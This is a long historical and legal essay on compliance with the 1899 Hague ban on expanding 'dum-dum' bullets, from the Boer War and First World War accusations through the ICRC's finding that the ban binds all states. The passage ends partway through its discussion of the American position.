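# Compliance with the 1899 Ban on Expanding Bullets and Its Entry into Customary Law

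## The 1899 Declaration and the accusations of the Boer War

An expanding bullet is built to widen or flatten when it hits flesh, usually because its tip is soft, hollow or cut. Its popular name, "dum-dum", comes from an ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, which made one type for British troops in India in the 1890s. In July 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted Hague Declaration (IV, 3), and the states that joined it promised not to use such bullets in wars with one another. Fewer than forty states have ever joined, but many lawyers regard the ban as binding on every state. The United States government rejects that view.

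That gap raises the questions of how far armies kept the promise and how a treaty with so few parties could come to bind states that never joined it. These questions first arose in the war that began in October 1899 between Britain and the two Boer republics of South Africa.

### Why Britain made an expanding bullet

In the late 1880s European armies changed to small-calibre rifles that fired at much higher speeds. A bare lead bullet strips against the grooves of the barrel at such speeds, so manufacturers wrapped the lead in harder metal. The British version was the Mark II cartridge for the .303-inch Lee-Metford rifle. According to the South African Military History Society, the bullet's jacket covered everything except the base. This type of bullet, called a full metal jacket, does not readily expand because hard metal covers the lead core at the tip. The Mark II bullet was likely to pass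 straight through a man and do little damage unless it struck a vital organ.

British soldiers soon lost confidence in the Mark II bullet. On the Chitral expedition of 1895, near the Afghan frontier, tribesmen kept charging after one or more hits, and many later recovered fully. Captain Neville Bertie-Clay of the Dum Dum factory responded by shortening the jacket so that about a millimetre of lead showed at the tip. The tip spread when it struck flesh, so the bullet cut a wider channel and gave up more of its energy inside the body. British troops fired it in the Tirah campaign of 1897, where a hit on a limb at close quarters almost always meant amputation. Beyond about 400 yards, the bullet had slowed so much that its wounds resembled those of the Mark II.

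The War Office in London preferred its own designs. The Mark III was withdrawn almost at once because of production problems, according to Andrew's *Over a Century of Service*, a history of the .303 cartridge. The Mark IV, adopted in February 1898, had a hole three-eighths of an inch deep in its nose, and the pressure of wet tissue burst the nose open. Firing could also soften the lead core until it squirted out through the hole and left the jacket in the barrel, where it might wreck the rifle at the next shot. The Mark V was nearly the same bullet, with antimony added to harden the lead. People on both sides of the later quarrel called all of these bullets dum-dums, so it is hard to tell which bullet many of the accusations refer to.

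### The text, the clause and the parties

At The Hague, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that expanding bullets were necessary in colonial wars because ordinary bullets did not stop the enemies fought there. Captain William Crozier, for the United States, argued that the conference should judge a bullet by the wound it caused rather than by its construction. The ban passed by 22 votes to two, with Britain and the United States opposed.

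The states that joined agreed not to use "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", as translated in the Avalon Project's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* (1998). The text gives as examples bullets whose hard envelope leaves part of the core bare or has cuts in it. The preamble invokes the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which restricted explosive bullets, which carry a charge that detonates on impact. Both texts rest on the idea of superfluous injury, meaning injury or suffering beyond what is needed to put a combatant out of action. If an ordinary bullet already takes a soldier out of the fight, a bullet that also shatters the limb adds suffering without any military gain. Ardagh denied that the ordinary bullet was enough to take a soldier out of the fight. Crozier accepted the principle but wanted a rule that stated it directly, without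 singling out a type of bullet.

The Declaration applies only in a war between states that have joined it. Under its general participation clause, it stops binding them once a non-party joins one side of the war. Suppose states A and B have joined the Declaration and state C has not. If A and B go to war, neither may use expanding bullets. If C then enters on A's side, the treaty no longer binds anyone in that war, and A and B may use the bullets even against each other. The treaty does not cover a war between A and C alone.

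The conference adopted the declaration on 29 July 1899, and it entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*. The Dutch government keeps the official record as depositary, so its list is the best authority on which states have joined. Published counts of the parties vary widely. *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition* (Parks, 2010) gives 31, a later article in the Small Arms Defense Journal gives 34, and *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets, 1899*, on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, gives 59.

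The Dutch Treaty Database has 38 entries for the declaration. Twenty-two states signed in 1899 and later ratified, which made the declaration binding on them. Four states that had not signed became bound by acceding, Portugal, the United Kingdom and Nicaragua in 1907 and Ethiopia in 1935. The other twelve succeeded to the commitments of states from which they had emerged. Three of the 38 no longer exist (Austria-Hungary, the united kingdom of Sweden and Norway, and Yugoslavia), which leaves 35 current parties. The figure of 34 fits the list as it stood before Ukraine confirmed its succession in 2015. The figure of 59 is close to the sum of the 22 signatures and the 38 entries, so it probably counts many states twice.

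### How a rule can bind states that never joined

A treaty binds only its parties. Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states because they generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explained the usual test in *Customary law* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2005). One element is state practice, which covers what states do and what they officially say, including the weapons their armies use, their military manuals, their wartime communiqués and their protests. To create a rule, practice must be virtually uniform, extensive and representative, but it need not be universal.

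The other element is opinio juris, a state's belief that the law requires it to act as it does. If an army avoids expanding bullets because they jam its guns, its conduct counts as state practice but is not evidence of such a belief.

According to Henckaerts, conduct that contradicts a rule need not prevent the rule from forming, so long as other states condemn the conduct or the government responsible denies it. Even a false denial can therefore support a rule, but only if the government is denying that it broke the law. The Boer War shows how hard that can be to establish.

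### A war outside the treaty

The Declaration never applied to the war, which began on 11 October 1899 and ended in 1902. Britain had not signed it. Neither the Transvaal nor the Orange Free State appears on the Dutch depositary's list, and the Transvaal had taken no part in the conference. The treaty came into force only when the war was nearly eleven months old. Britain had also reached no understanding with the republics about expanding bullets, as a War Office minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1 March 1900). Andrew counts Britain among the contracting parties of 1899 and concludes that the Mark V violated the Hague rules, but the Dutch list rules that out.

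W. Hays Parks, the US Defense Department lawyer who counted 31 parties, made a different mistake about the sequence of events when he described the Declaration in his 2010 talk as largely a German protest against British operations in the Boer War, "then in progress". The conference had adopted the text 74 days before the war broke out. The article in the Small Arms Defense Journal attributes a similar motive to the Dutch delegation, and the same dates count against that claim. Opposition to the war cannot have produced the ban, though ill feeling over British policy towards the Boers may well have influenced the debate in the summer of 1899.

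### The charge against the British

The accusation that Britain had sent expanding bullets to South Africa was true, and ministers admitted it before the war. In July 1899 two Irish members of Parliament, Michael Davitt and John Dillon, pressed George Wyndham, the Under-Secretary of State for War, about the Mark IV bullet. Wyndham answered that a supply had gone to South Africa and that the bullet was "constructed to expand on impact" (Hansard, 10 July 1899). The next day he added that it had been the army's service bullet since February 1898 and that troops in South Africa had received it as such (Hansard, 11 July 1899). Two days later he said that Mark IV ammunition would go with any machine guns sent there (Hansard, 13 July 1899).

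Once the fighting began, the argument moved from supply to use. Two weeks into the war, Wyndham told Dillon that British troops had used no hollow-pointed bullets, and he brought a Mark II into the chamber to show what they were firing (Hansard, 26 October 1899). He gave the fullest official account the following spring (Hansard, 23 March 1900). He said the original garrison had held the Mark IV, but the army had recalled it unused and put it in ammunition stores. The Mark V, he said, had also been recalled unused. When Dillon asked whether the troops had held many millions of Mark IV rounds, Wyndham replied only that the rounds had been recalled. He did not know whether any had gone back to England.

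The size of the stock remains uncertain. A year later another member, Herbert Lewis, put the total at 50 million Mark IV bullets and said the army had recently broken up 4.5 million of them. According to Hansard for 29 March 1901, the minister who answered him neither accepted nor disputed the numbers, and said only that the order dated from June 1898, before the Declaration. Lewis's figure was for the whole stock, so it does not show how many bullets had gone to South Africa.

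Later writers contradict the claim that nobody fired these bullets. The South African Military History Society says there is proof that British soldiers fired some Mark IV cartridges when the Boers attacked an armoured train, though its article does not present it. Andrew reports that battlefield finds show that British forces used the Mark IV and the Boers used soft-pointed ammunition. These finds are better evidence than a minister's assurance from London, but the Boers captured British ammunition, so a Mark IV cartridge in the ground does not by itself show who fired it. Some isolated use by British troops is likely, given how much of the ammunition the garrison had held, but these accounts contain no evidence that it was generally issued during the war.

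The evidence that the Mark III was used in the war is weaker still. The Small Arms Defense Journal article states that British forces did not use it, but acknowledges that some New Zealand soldiers may have brought small amounts without permission. The article also treats the Mark III as the Dum Dum bullet, whereas Andrew describes them as separate designs and notes that no loaded Mark III round is known to survive. New Zealand did manufacture the Mark IV, so any expanding bullets New Zealanders carried may have been Mark IVs.

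At Dundee, in Natal, the Boers captured ammunition cases marked "Dum-Dum". The cases probably did not incriminate the British, since a factory's name on a box is poor evidence of how the bullets inside will behave. A war correspondent whose text appears on the blog *the developing politics of dying* (2013) pointed out that the Dum Dum factory made several kinds of ammunition, and reported that these cases held regulation cartridges. He also examined the claim of Webster Davis, a supporter of the Boers, who was exhibiting split bullets of English make as proof against the British army. The correspondent identified them as sporting bullets by Eley of London, sold to the Boers for hunting and impossible to fire from a Lee-Metford. He was openly hostile to Davis, and his word alone does not settle the matter.

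### The charge against the Boers

British complaints were mainly about sporting ammunition and altered ordinary bullets. In February 1900 Lord Roberts, the British commander, reported that six of his men had been wounded by Mauser rifle bullets with four slits cut in the jacket, and that a Boer prisoner had been carrying sixty of these bullets. The War Office said it had no information when asked whether anyone had questioned the prisoner about where he got them. Their source mattered because it could help show whether individual men were cutting the bullets themselves or their government was issuing them already cut.

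A month later Wyndham told the Commons that Roberts had found "expansive" bullets in the laager, or fortified camp, of the Boer general Piet Cronjé. He said there was "no doubt" that such bullets had wounded British soldiers, and cited many medical reports. Dillon asked to see the reports, but Hansard for 26 March 1900 records no answer.

The reports might not have settled much, because it was hard to identify a bullet from the wound it made. Surgeons saw many bullet wounds, and George Makins, a consulting surgeon with the British force, made those from small-calibre bullets the main subject of *Surgical Experiences in South Africa, 1899-1900* (1901). After the battle of Omdurman in 1898, an army doctor, Major Mathias, had examined a young man hit by the Mark IV. Andrew quotes the description of a small, clean entry wound above the knee, a shattered joint behind it, and no exit wound. Mathias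 knew what the British had been firing, but surgeons in South Africa often had to guess. A fully jacketed bullet travelling fast enough can also produce an explosive effect in the body, and Clinton Dent, a surgeon writing in 1900, warned that the two could be confused. A shattered bone was therefore consistent with a dum-dum but did not prove that one had been used, unless the surgeon also recovered the bullet.

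Roberts protested to the presidents of both republics. President Steyn of the Orange Free State replied that the republics had neither bought such bullets nor allowed their use, and that they had taken some Lee-Metford dum-dums from the British. A New Zealand newspaper summarised his reply (*Telegraphic News*, Papers Past). Arthur Balfour, the government's leader in the Commons, said that as far as he knew, the published reports of the exchange were complete and accurate (Hansard, 29 March 1900).

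Steyn's denial and Roberts's discovery can both be true. Boer fighters often brought their own rifles, and English firms had sold them hunting cartridges for years. The bullets in Cronjé's camp show that some men had them, but not that any government supplied them. The South African Military History Society concludes only that the Boers appear to have used soft-nosed sporting rounds occasionally, or to have tampered with the points of issued ones, and the evidence does not support a stronger conclusion.

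### Why the British went back to the older bullet

Britain was legally free to use the Mark IV and the Mark V, but it fought the war with the Mark II. The official explanation was that the ammunition had malfunctioned. In July 1899 accidents with the Mark IV at the Bisley rifle ranges led to an inquiry, and Wyndham said that the army would keep issuing the bullet unless the inquiry found a defect (Hansard, 13 July 1899). Eleven days later he announced that troops at foreign stations would use it only for practice. Dillon had asked whether the War Office would stop the use of the Mark IV in South Africa, citing both the condemnation of expanding bullets at The Hague and the failure at Bisley. Wyndham replied that Dillon was confusing two separate questions (Hansard, 24 July 1899). He said that the restriction followed from the inquiry, and that the government would do nothing about the conference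 until its representative had sent a final report. Wyndham had a motive to say this, since a minister would not want to appear to take orders from a foreign conference. But the fault was real and well attested, and the decision came before the conference had adopted the final text. Andrew also reports a July order for the command in South Africa to issue only the Mark II on mobilisation.

The War Office designed the Mark V to fix the malfunction and approved it a week after the war began. Senior officers asked for it but were refused, according to the South African Military History Society, which relies here on the historian E. M. Spiers. Malfunction does not explain this refusal, which the Society attributes to race, since the Boers were white. Andrew likewise writes that Britain considered these bullets acceptable only against people it regarded as savages. Later events support this explanation.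 In 1903 Britain resumed production of the Mark V and sent it to Somaliland after a British detachment there was nearly destroyed, though nobody knows how much of it troops fired. In 1906 colonial forces used it against the Zulu.

Publicity also encouraged the government to return to the older bullet. Irish members of Parliament raised the subject repeatedly, and the *Daily Mail* praised the government for the change. The dates rule out legal duty as a reason for the October 1899 order, but not the government's own scruples about shooting Europeans with expanding bullets or its fear of the newspapers. Both led to the order, and they are hard to separate.

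Britain took on that duty on 30 August 1907, when its minister at The Hague notified the Dutch government that it was joining the Declaration, in a letter printed in the Foreign Office's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). Joining put few new limits on Britain. By then the army had a fully jacketed service bullet, the Mark VI, whose jacket had been made thinner in the hope that it would rupture on impact, though it rarely did. The Declaration also covered only wars between its parties, so it did not restrict Britain's colonial campaigns.

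### Denial in place of defence

In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2003), Coupland and Loye wrote that they knew of many years of alleged violations but no proven ones. The Declaration did not apply to the Boer War, so neither side could have violated it there. The accusations made during the war are useful as evidence of what each government thought it could safely admit.

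Either side could have answered that it was breaking no rule. Ardagh had openly defended the expanding bullet at The Hague, and Wyndham had described its purpose to Parliament without embarrassment as late as July 1899. Once the enemy was European, British officials stopped defending it. Wyndham denied that British troops had fired the bullets, and Steyn denied that the republics had bought them. Roberts complained of the bullets and the misuse of the white flag in the same protest, which suggests that he regarded both as offences against the accepted conduct of war.

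Under Henckaerts's test, such protests and denials count as state practice because they are official statements about a weapon. They are much weaker as evidence of opinio juris. The War Office acknowledged during the dispute that it had no agreement with the republics on expanding bullets, and neither Wyndham's answers nor the summary of Steyn's reply cites a legal rule. Both governments treated the expanding bullet as a disgrace in a war between white armies before a treaty required either to give it up, and Britain kept supplying the same bullet for its colonial wars.

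## The charges of the First World War and the ammunition of later wars

The Declaration applied to the war that broke out in Europe in August 1914, though it had not applied to the Boer War. Germany, Austria-Hungary, France, Russia, Belgium and Serbia had joined it, and Britain had followed in 1907. An army that issued expanding bullets would therefore be violating a treaty obligation to its enemy.

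Under the general participation clause, the Declaration ceased to bind the belligerents once a non-party entered the war on either side. The United States had never become a party, so its entry in April 1917 released them all, though the entry of a smaller non-party could have done so sooner. The main accusations came in 1914 and 1915, when the German and British governments were both still quoting the Declaration as law.

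### The cartridges at Longwy

On 7 September 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II sent a telegram of protest to President Woodrow Wilson of the neutral United States. According to the text in *Kaiser Wilhelm II's Letter to President Wilson*, he said that German troops had found thousands of dum-dum cartridges, "made by special government machinery", in the captured French fortress of Longwy, and more on enemy soldiers, including British ones. He then defended the destruction of the Belgian town of Louvain as a response to attacks by civilians, so his complaint about bullets also served to defend his own army. Wilson answered that the United States could not take definite action, according to the New Zealand Herald's *The Kaisers Protest* (1914).

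The German ambassador in Washington, Count von Bernstorff, gave more detail in October. In a statement printed under the headline *Claim to Have Found Hollow-Top Bullets on French Prisoners*, he described steel-jacketed bullets with a hole bored in the tip, five millimetres wide and seven deep. He said German troops had also found a device near Longwy for boring out finished cartridges, along with whole cases of cartridges altered this way. He had no doubt that the French army had issued this ammunition. He said other prisoners had carried bullets whose noses they had cut or split on their officers' orders.

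A boring machine and full cases would be much better evidence of official issue than a filed bullet in one man's pouch. But Bernstorff named no neutral observer who had examined either, and cartridges in a fortress do not show that anyone fired them at Germans. In 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015), Paul Cornish of the Imperial War Museums writes that the Germans had flimsy grounds for accusing the French. Hagen Schönrich goes further in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, writing that historians now accept that no belligerent used dum-dums systematically by order.

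In December Bernstorff also told the Secretary of State, William Jennings Bryan, that an American manufacturer, the Union Metallic Cartridge Company, had supplied the British army with eight million cartridges with "mushroom bullets" since October. Bryan replied in January 1915 with figures from the company, and a New Zealand newspaper printed the reply as *Bowled Out*. The company said it had made just over 117,000 of these cartridges and sold 109,000, all for sport, and that no foreign military rifle could fire them. Its list of buyers showed only 960 cartridges going to British North America and 100 to British East Africa.

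The company had an obvious motive for denying the charge, but it gave Bryan a detailed list that others could check. Bernstorff had offered only information "the accuracy of which is not to be doubted". Bryan refused to investigate how the belligerents were fighting, citing American neutrality, but promised that Wilson would use his influence against any such sales if Germany produced evidence of them.

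### The British revolver and rifle bullets

The German complaint about British revolver ammunition was better founded. The .455 Mark IV cartridge had a flat-nosed bullet of bare lead, known as a "man-stopper". According to Cornish, the British army hastily withdrew it from the front after Germany complained officially. The army kept other bare lead .455 cartridges in service, although they too were likely to expand.

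The War Office publicly insisted that the Mark IV was lawful. In a statement reprinted in New Zealand in January 1915 as *Dum-Dum Bullets*, it argued first that the bullet was solid, with no hard envelope around a softer core. This is a weak defence, because the Declaration bans any bullet that expands or flattens easily and mentions the partly covered core only as an example. The War Office also said that in its tests the flat-nosed bullet had widened less than the ordinary conical one. That would have been a good answer, but the War Office included no measurements in the statement and relied instead on a supporting report by the surgeon Sir Victor Horsley. The army may have withdrawn the bullet because it doubted these arguments or because it wanted to deny the Germans a propaganda point.

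The Germans also alleged that the British had designed their standard rifle bullet, the .303 Mark VII, so that soldiers could break off its nose. They said the tool for this was a finger-grip on the magazine cut-off, a part of the Lee-Enfield rifle. Cornish finds no substance in the claim. The War Office replied that the jacket covered the whole core except at the base, as it did on the German bullet, and acknowledged that both countries' ordinary rifle ammunition was lawful.

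A German soldier, Ernst Pauleit, tested the allegation. In a diary entry of 27 October 1914, reproduced by the University of Stuttgart, he wrote that he had found an English rifle, studied it and made one of the banned bullets. He meant to keep some as proof. His experiment showed that a man could turn a Mark VII into an expanding bullet, but not that the designers had intended this or that British soldiers were doing it.

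### The British accusations

The War Office made its own charges in the same statement. It said British forces in Togoland, a German colony in West Africa, had found three types of soft-nosed bullet on dead and captured enemy troops in August 1914. Large-calibre bullets of this kind had wounded every British casualty treated in the British hospitals there, shattering bones and forcing surgeons to amputate. It also said that on 19 September British troops in France had found soft-nosed bullets on dead and captured men of the Landwehr, a German reserve force.

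The large calibre suggests an innocent explanation for at least some of the Togoland wounds. Several armies were short of modern rifles and issued old ones that fired bare lead bullets. Cornish lists the Turks, the Russians, the Italians and the Germans in Africa among them. These bullets expanded on impact and could cause worse wounds than any pistol bullet, but governments accepted that the Hague rules did not outlaw them. Their acceptance is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Declaration, and it made the German protest over the Mark IV revolver bullet look selective.

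Old rifles do not explain everything the War Office reported. It described some of the captured bullets as having a thin, hard jacket that left part of the core bare, which is the Declaration's own example of a banned bullet. Sporting cartridges would fit that description, as they did in South Africa, but the War Office did not say who made the bullets or how the men got them. The evidence that some German troops had these bullets is stronger than the evidence that the German army issued them.

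In May 1915 the Evening Post's *Pure Imagination* (1915) reported that many German military surgeons had accused the British of using dum-dums, but that a leading Bavarian medical journal had investigated at length and dismissed the charge as a product of the imagination. An admission from the accusers' own side would carry great weight, but the report is a two-sentence cable that does not name the journal, and it came from London, where there was good reason to welcome such news.

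### Why jacketed bullets made such wounds

The wounds the surgeons reported may have been real. Between 1899 and 1911, France, Germany, Russia and Britain replaced their round-nosed rifle bullets with pointed ones, which flew farther and more accurately. According to Parks, Germany's new bullet of 1905 weighed 154 grains instead of 226 and left the barrel at 2,880 feet per second instead of 2,093. The change also affected what the bullet did inside a body, which few people understood in 1914.

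A pointed bullet carries most of its weight towards the rear, so it tends to swing round and travel tail first. The grooves of the rifle barrel prevent this by making the bullet spin, which holds the point forward. That spin is enough to keep the bullet steady in air but not in flesh, which is far denser. The bullet enters point first, travels some distance and then begins to turn. Once it is sideways, it cuts a much wider track, slows sharply and gives up its energy to the tissue. It may then continue base first. At ranges up to about 250 metres, it may still be moving so fast that the strain of turning breaks the jacket, and the pieces cause further wounds.

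Soldiers called this tumbling. Parks objects to the word because the bullet usually turns through half a circle and rarely goes end over end. The distance it travels before turning also varies, so the same type of bullet can leave a neat hole in one man and a large cavity in another. Someone who had seen the first wound might well conclude that a different type of bullet had caused the second. Cornish writes that people often blamed dum-dums for wounds made by tumbling bullets, and considers those wounds arguably worse than the ones dum-dums made.

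In 1914 the British doctor W. F. Stevenson wrote in the *British Medical Journal* that it was ironic to call Germany's pointed bullet more humane than the old British expanding ones, because the German bullet tumbled at the slightest resistance (Chas 2026, *Against the laws of humanity*). It was still hard to identify a bullet from the wound alone in the Second World War, as it had been in South Africa. Parks quotes an official American study of men wounded on the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944, which found nothing to distinguish the wounds made by Japanese rifles from those made by American ones. Rifles of both kinds had shattered kidneys, livers and spleens.

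Some soldiers did make expanding bullets by filing down the tips, cutting notches in them, or reversing the bullets in their cartridges. Schönrich cites surviving projectiles and severe wounds as evidence. Cornish doubts that this helped the soldiers much, since an altered bullet flew badly, might damage the rifle and was not certain to wound more severely. A soldier who files his own bullets breaks the rule, but his conduct is little evidence of what his government believed the law to be unless his officers ordered or tolerated it. Bernstorff claimed that the French gave such orders, but the later historians do not support him.

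### Accusations after 1918

Because Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation, they suggested in 2003 that one could regard the Declaration as an effective treaty.

The Declaration was out of force in many of the century's largest wars, which weakens that conclusion. It stopped applying to the First World War when the United States entered in 1917, and to the Second when the United States entered in December 1941. It did not govern the fighting in Korea or Vietnam because the United States took part in both. Accusations are also hard to prove, as the Boer War had shown.

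The Small Arms Defense Journal considers compliance to have been general, with one exception. During the Second World War, the German High Command allowed snipers on the Eastern Front to shoot at soldiers with "B" cartridges, which were made for spotting the fall of shots from aircraft. Because these bullets were explosive, their use concerns the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and is not evidence of a breach of the 1899 ban.

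The same is true of an earlier charge against Austria-Hungary. Its army issued an 8-millimetre explosive cartridge for finding the range, and Allied newspapers claimed that troops had fired it at people. Professor Rudolphe Archibald Reiss investigated atrocities in Serbia and published photographs to support this claim. Cornish finds Reiss's evidence more convincing than the newspapers' but leaves open how widespread the practice was and whether the army had approved it. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) explains that the 1868 treaty also bound its parties only in wars among themselves. Its force in the world wars therefore raises the same difficulty as that of the 1899 ban.

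In 1991, when Slovenia was breaking away from Yugoslavia, the Yugoslav defence ministry accused Slovene forces of using "soft-nosed bullets" that caused "disproportionate and needless injury". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* cites this complaint in its discussion of civil wars but does not report that anyone confirmed it. The ministry was accusing an enemy whose army it dismissed as the "so-called armed forces of Slovenia", so the complaint is better evidence of what the Yugoslav government thought unacceptable than of what the Slovenes fired.

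### Attempts to restrict the small-calibre bullet

By the 1970s the argument had moved to full-metal-jacket bullets. In the 1960s the United States had adopted the M16 rifle, which fired a light 5.56-millimetre bullet at high speed. The rifle's manufacturer, Colt, had advertised the ammunition's "tumbling action". Critics of the Vietnam War accepted this claim and compared the bullet to a dum-dum.

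Sweden proposed new rules on small-calibre bullets at a United Nations conference in Geneva between 1978 and 1980. Parks, who negotiated for the United States, recalls a working group of only five people, two Swedes and three Americans. The conference saw no need for a new agreement. Switzerland made another attempt in 1995 at a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that came out of the Geneva conference, and held four annual meetings of experts starting in 1998. Switzerland failed again in 2001, and the next year its foreign ministry announced that it would stop paying for the effort.

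Parks attributes both proposals to self-interest. He says that Sweden opposed the Vietnam War and had its own rifle to sell, and that Switzerland wanted to keep an expensive ballistics range open. He had argued against the proposals himself, and the motives he describes do not affect how severe the wounds are. His more useful point is that nearly every army already used pointed bullets, so a ban based on wounds could have outlawed the voting governments' own ammunition.

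In 1989, for example, Martin Fackler, an American army surgeon, published results from firing the American and German versions of the standard NATO 7.62-millimetre cartridge into gelatine. The American bullet stayed in one piece, while the German one, which had a thinner jacket, broke up. Coupland and Loye, who were far more sympathetic to the ban than Parks, also concluded that following its exact wording does not always prevent the very large wounds it was meant to prevent.

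### Whether armies were obeying the law

Parks argues that governments kept to jacketed bullets mainly because these fed reliably into their weapons, especially machine guns. He denies that armies avoided expanding bullets out of a sense of legal obligation, and notes that most of these governments had never joined the Declaration. If he is right, a century of restraint is state practice without opinio juris. The Small Arms Defense Journal adds that armies saw no need for any other kind of bullet and wanted to carry as few types of ammunition as possible.

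The history of the jacketed bullet supports him. Trobec describes a Swedish proposal of 1874 to extend the ban on explosive bullets to soft lead ones because they caused similar wounds. It failed because replacing lead with harder metal would have cost too much. By 1899 smokeless powder had forced armies to buy jacketed bullets anyway, so most of them could comply with the Declaration by continuing to use the bullets they had. Britain, which had the most use for an expanding bullet, had found that the Mark IV could break apart in the barrel and did not authorise it for machine guns.

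His explanation does not work for the .455 revolver bullet. A soldier loads a revolver's chambers by hand, so a soft or flat-nosed bullet has no feeding mechanism to jam. Withdrawing the Mark IV in wartime also made supply harder. The army did it after an official German complaint. Britain was by then a party to the Declaration, and the War Office then defended the bullet by comparing it with the treaty's wording. British ministers had not argued in those terms during the Boer War. Their successors may have cared more about the army's reputation than about the law, but they clearly thought others would judge them by the Declaration.

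Beerhunter (2014), a contributor to the Great War Forum, recalls that the British finally put a jacket on the .455 bullet in the Second World War because the Germans still objected to bare lead. That would strengthen the case against Parks, but it is one man's recollection and he cites no document.

Legal caution also affected American ammunition. Military snipers wanted open-tip bullets, which have a small hole in the nose but are not designed to expand. The Small Arms Defense Journal complains that some reviewers delayed their adoption by judging them on appearance alone. Such a delay would make no sense if only reliability and supply mattered. The lawyers eventually approved such ammunition. In 2010 the US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps adopted the MK318, a 5.56-millimetre cartridge designed to shoot through car windows and doors from a short rifle, and one other government's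 legal review also came out in its favour. These reviews show that the United States took legal limits on bullets seriously, but not that it accepted the 1899 ban, because its reviewers asked whether a bullet was designed to cause superfluous injury.

The claim that armies had no need for expanding bullets is the weakest part of the argument. British officers had asked for them in South Africa. Parks himself describes British soldiers in recent wars having to shoot an enemy ten or more times with the jacketed 5.56-millimetre bullet before he stopped being a threat. He also acknowledges that counter-terrorist units wanted expanding ammunition because it is less likely to ricochet or pass through its target and hit a bystander. When the US Army chose a new service pistol in 2017, it bought both hollow-point and jacketed cartridges for it.

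Parks himself acknowledges that some weapons developed since about 1970 can fire expanding bullets reliably, yet armies still issue jacketed rifle ammunition. Cost, habit and simpler supply may account for that, but the poor feeding of expanding bullets explains less of it than it did in 1914.

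## The finding that the ban binds all states, and the American dissent

Many lawyers concluded that the law required armies to use jacketed rifle bullets, whatever their actual reasons for doing so, even if their states had never joined the 1899 Declaration. The fullest case for that view is a 2005 study of customary international law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. Under the study's Rule 77, the ban on expanding bullets applies to every state. The United States government denies that any such rule exists.

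### How the ICRC compiled the study

Government experts proposed the study in January 1995, and an international Red Cross conference commissioned it that December. The ICRC wanted to establish which rules apply when no treaty does, for example because a country at war has not joined the relevant treaty. Expanding bullets were an obvious case, since the Declaration had lapsed in both world wars and had never bound most states.

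Henckaerts (2007) reports in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* that the work took nearly ten years and involved more than 150 government and academic experts. Research projects in nearly fifty countries gathered national practice, and the ICRC drew on its own archives on nearly forty recent conflicts. Henckaerts edited the results with Louise Doswald-Beck of the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. They set out 161 rules in one volume and the supporting practice in another.

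The editors present each rule as customary law, but not its commentary. This matters for Rule 77 because the rule is broadly worded and the remarks on police use are in the commentary.

### The evidence for wars between states

Rule 77 bans the use of "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body". The editors took these words from the Declaration but left out its examples and its limits, including the general participation clause. *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) also applies the ban to both international armed conflicts (wars between states) and non-international armed conflicts (wars between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups).

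The case is much stronger for wars between states. The editors counted 34 states that had joined the Declaration, far too few to create a universal rule by themselves. But the low number makes the other evidence more useful, because a state that never joined must have a reason other than the treaty for banning the bullets. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found support for the ban in numerous military manuals, the criminal laws of many states and official statements, and many of the states concerned had never joined.

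The criminal laws are the best evidence of opinio juris. A government whose army avoids expanding bullets for purely practical reasons does not need to make their use a crime. However, some of these laws may only implement the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, so not all of them are independent evidence of custom.

Chas compares the manuals that Britain, Australia and Canada use to instruct their soldiers. All three condemn expanding bullets, but for different reasons. The British manual refers to the unnecessarily serious injuries they cause. The Australian manual includes them among weapons calculated or modified to cause unnecessary suffering. The Canadian manual bans them as indiscriminate in their effect, which is odd because an expanding bullet is less likely than a jacketed one to pass through its target and hit someone else.

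The reason for the ban affects how far it extends. If the ban is meant to prevent needless injury, a government could argue for an exception wherever the worse wound serves a purpose. The American manual allows legality to be decided bullet by bullet, but the other three manuals, as Chas describes them, do not.

### The case for non-international armed conflicts

The Declaration never covered wars within a state, so the editors had to rest this part of Rule 77 on other evidence. In 1995 the appeals judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia made the moral argument that what is inhumane in wars between states "cannot but be inhumane and inadmissible in civil strife". That gives states a good reason to adopt the same rule for both kinds of war, but it does not show that they had done so.

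Henckaerts points out that every treaty on the law of war adopted between 1996 and his reply in 2007 applied to both international and non-international armed conflicts. He adds that the editors assessed the evidence for non-international conflicts separately and described a rule as only "arguably" applicable in them when the evidence was thinner. He does not list Rule 77 among the rules qualified this way.

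That confidence is hard to justify. The ICRC study often argues that a weapons rule must extend to civil wars because armies carry the same weapons in civil and international wars. In *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*, William Boothby, an air commodore in the Royal Air Force writing in a personal capacity, does not find this argument especially convincing. Armies may use one type of ammunition everywhere because that is cheaper and simpler.

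He also notes that the British manual does not list expanding bullets among the weapons banned in non-international armed conflicts, although it bans weapons that cause superfluous injury. Yugoslavia's complaint about Slovene bullets in 1991 supports the wider rule, but it was a single unconfirmed accusation. States did not extend the war crime to these conflicts until 2010, five years after the study appeared.

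### What the United States has said

In 2005 Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck wrote that no state had asserted a right to use expanding bullets. The one possible exception they saw to the complete ban was the practice of the United States, which they called "ambiguous".

A text posted on Long Range Hunting, an American shooting forum, appears to come from a US military legal opinion. It describes the 1899 Declaration as still valid for the principle that a nation may not use an easily expanding bullet "for the purpose of unnecessarily aggravating the wound". This could be read as supporting the ban or as limiting it to bullets meant to aggravate wounds unnecessarily. Some American military teaching material for soldiers went further and included the statement that US practice accepted the ban as customary law.

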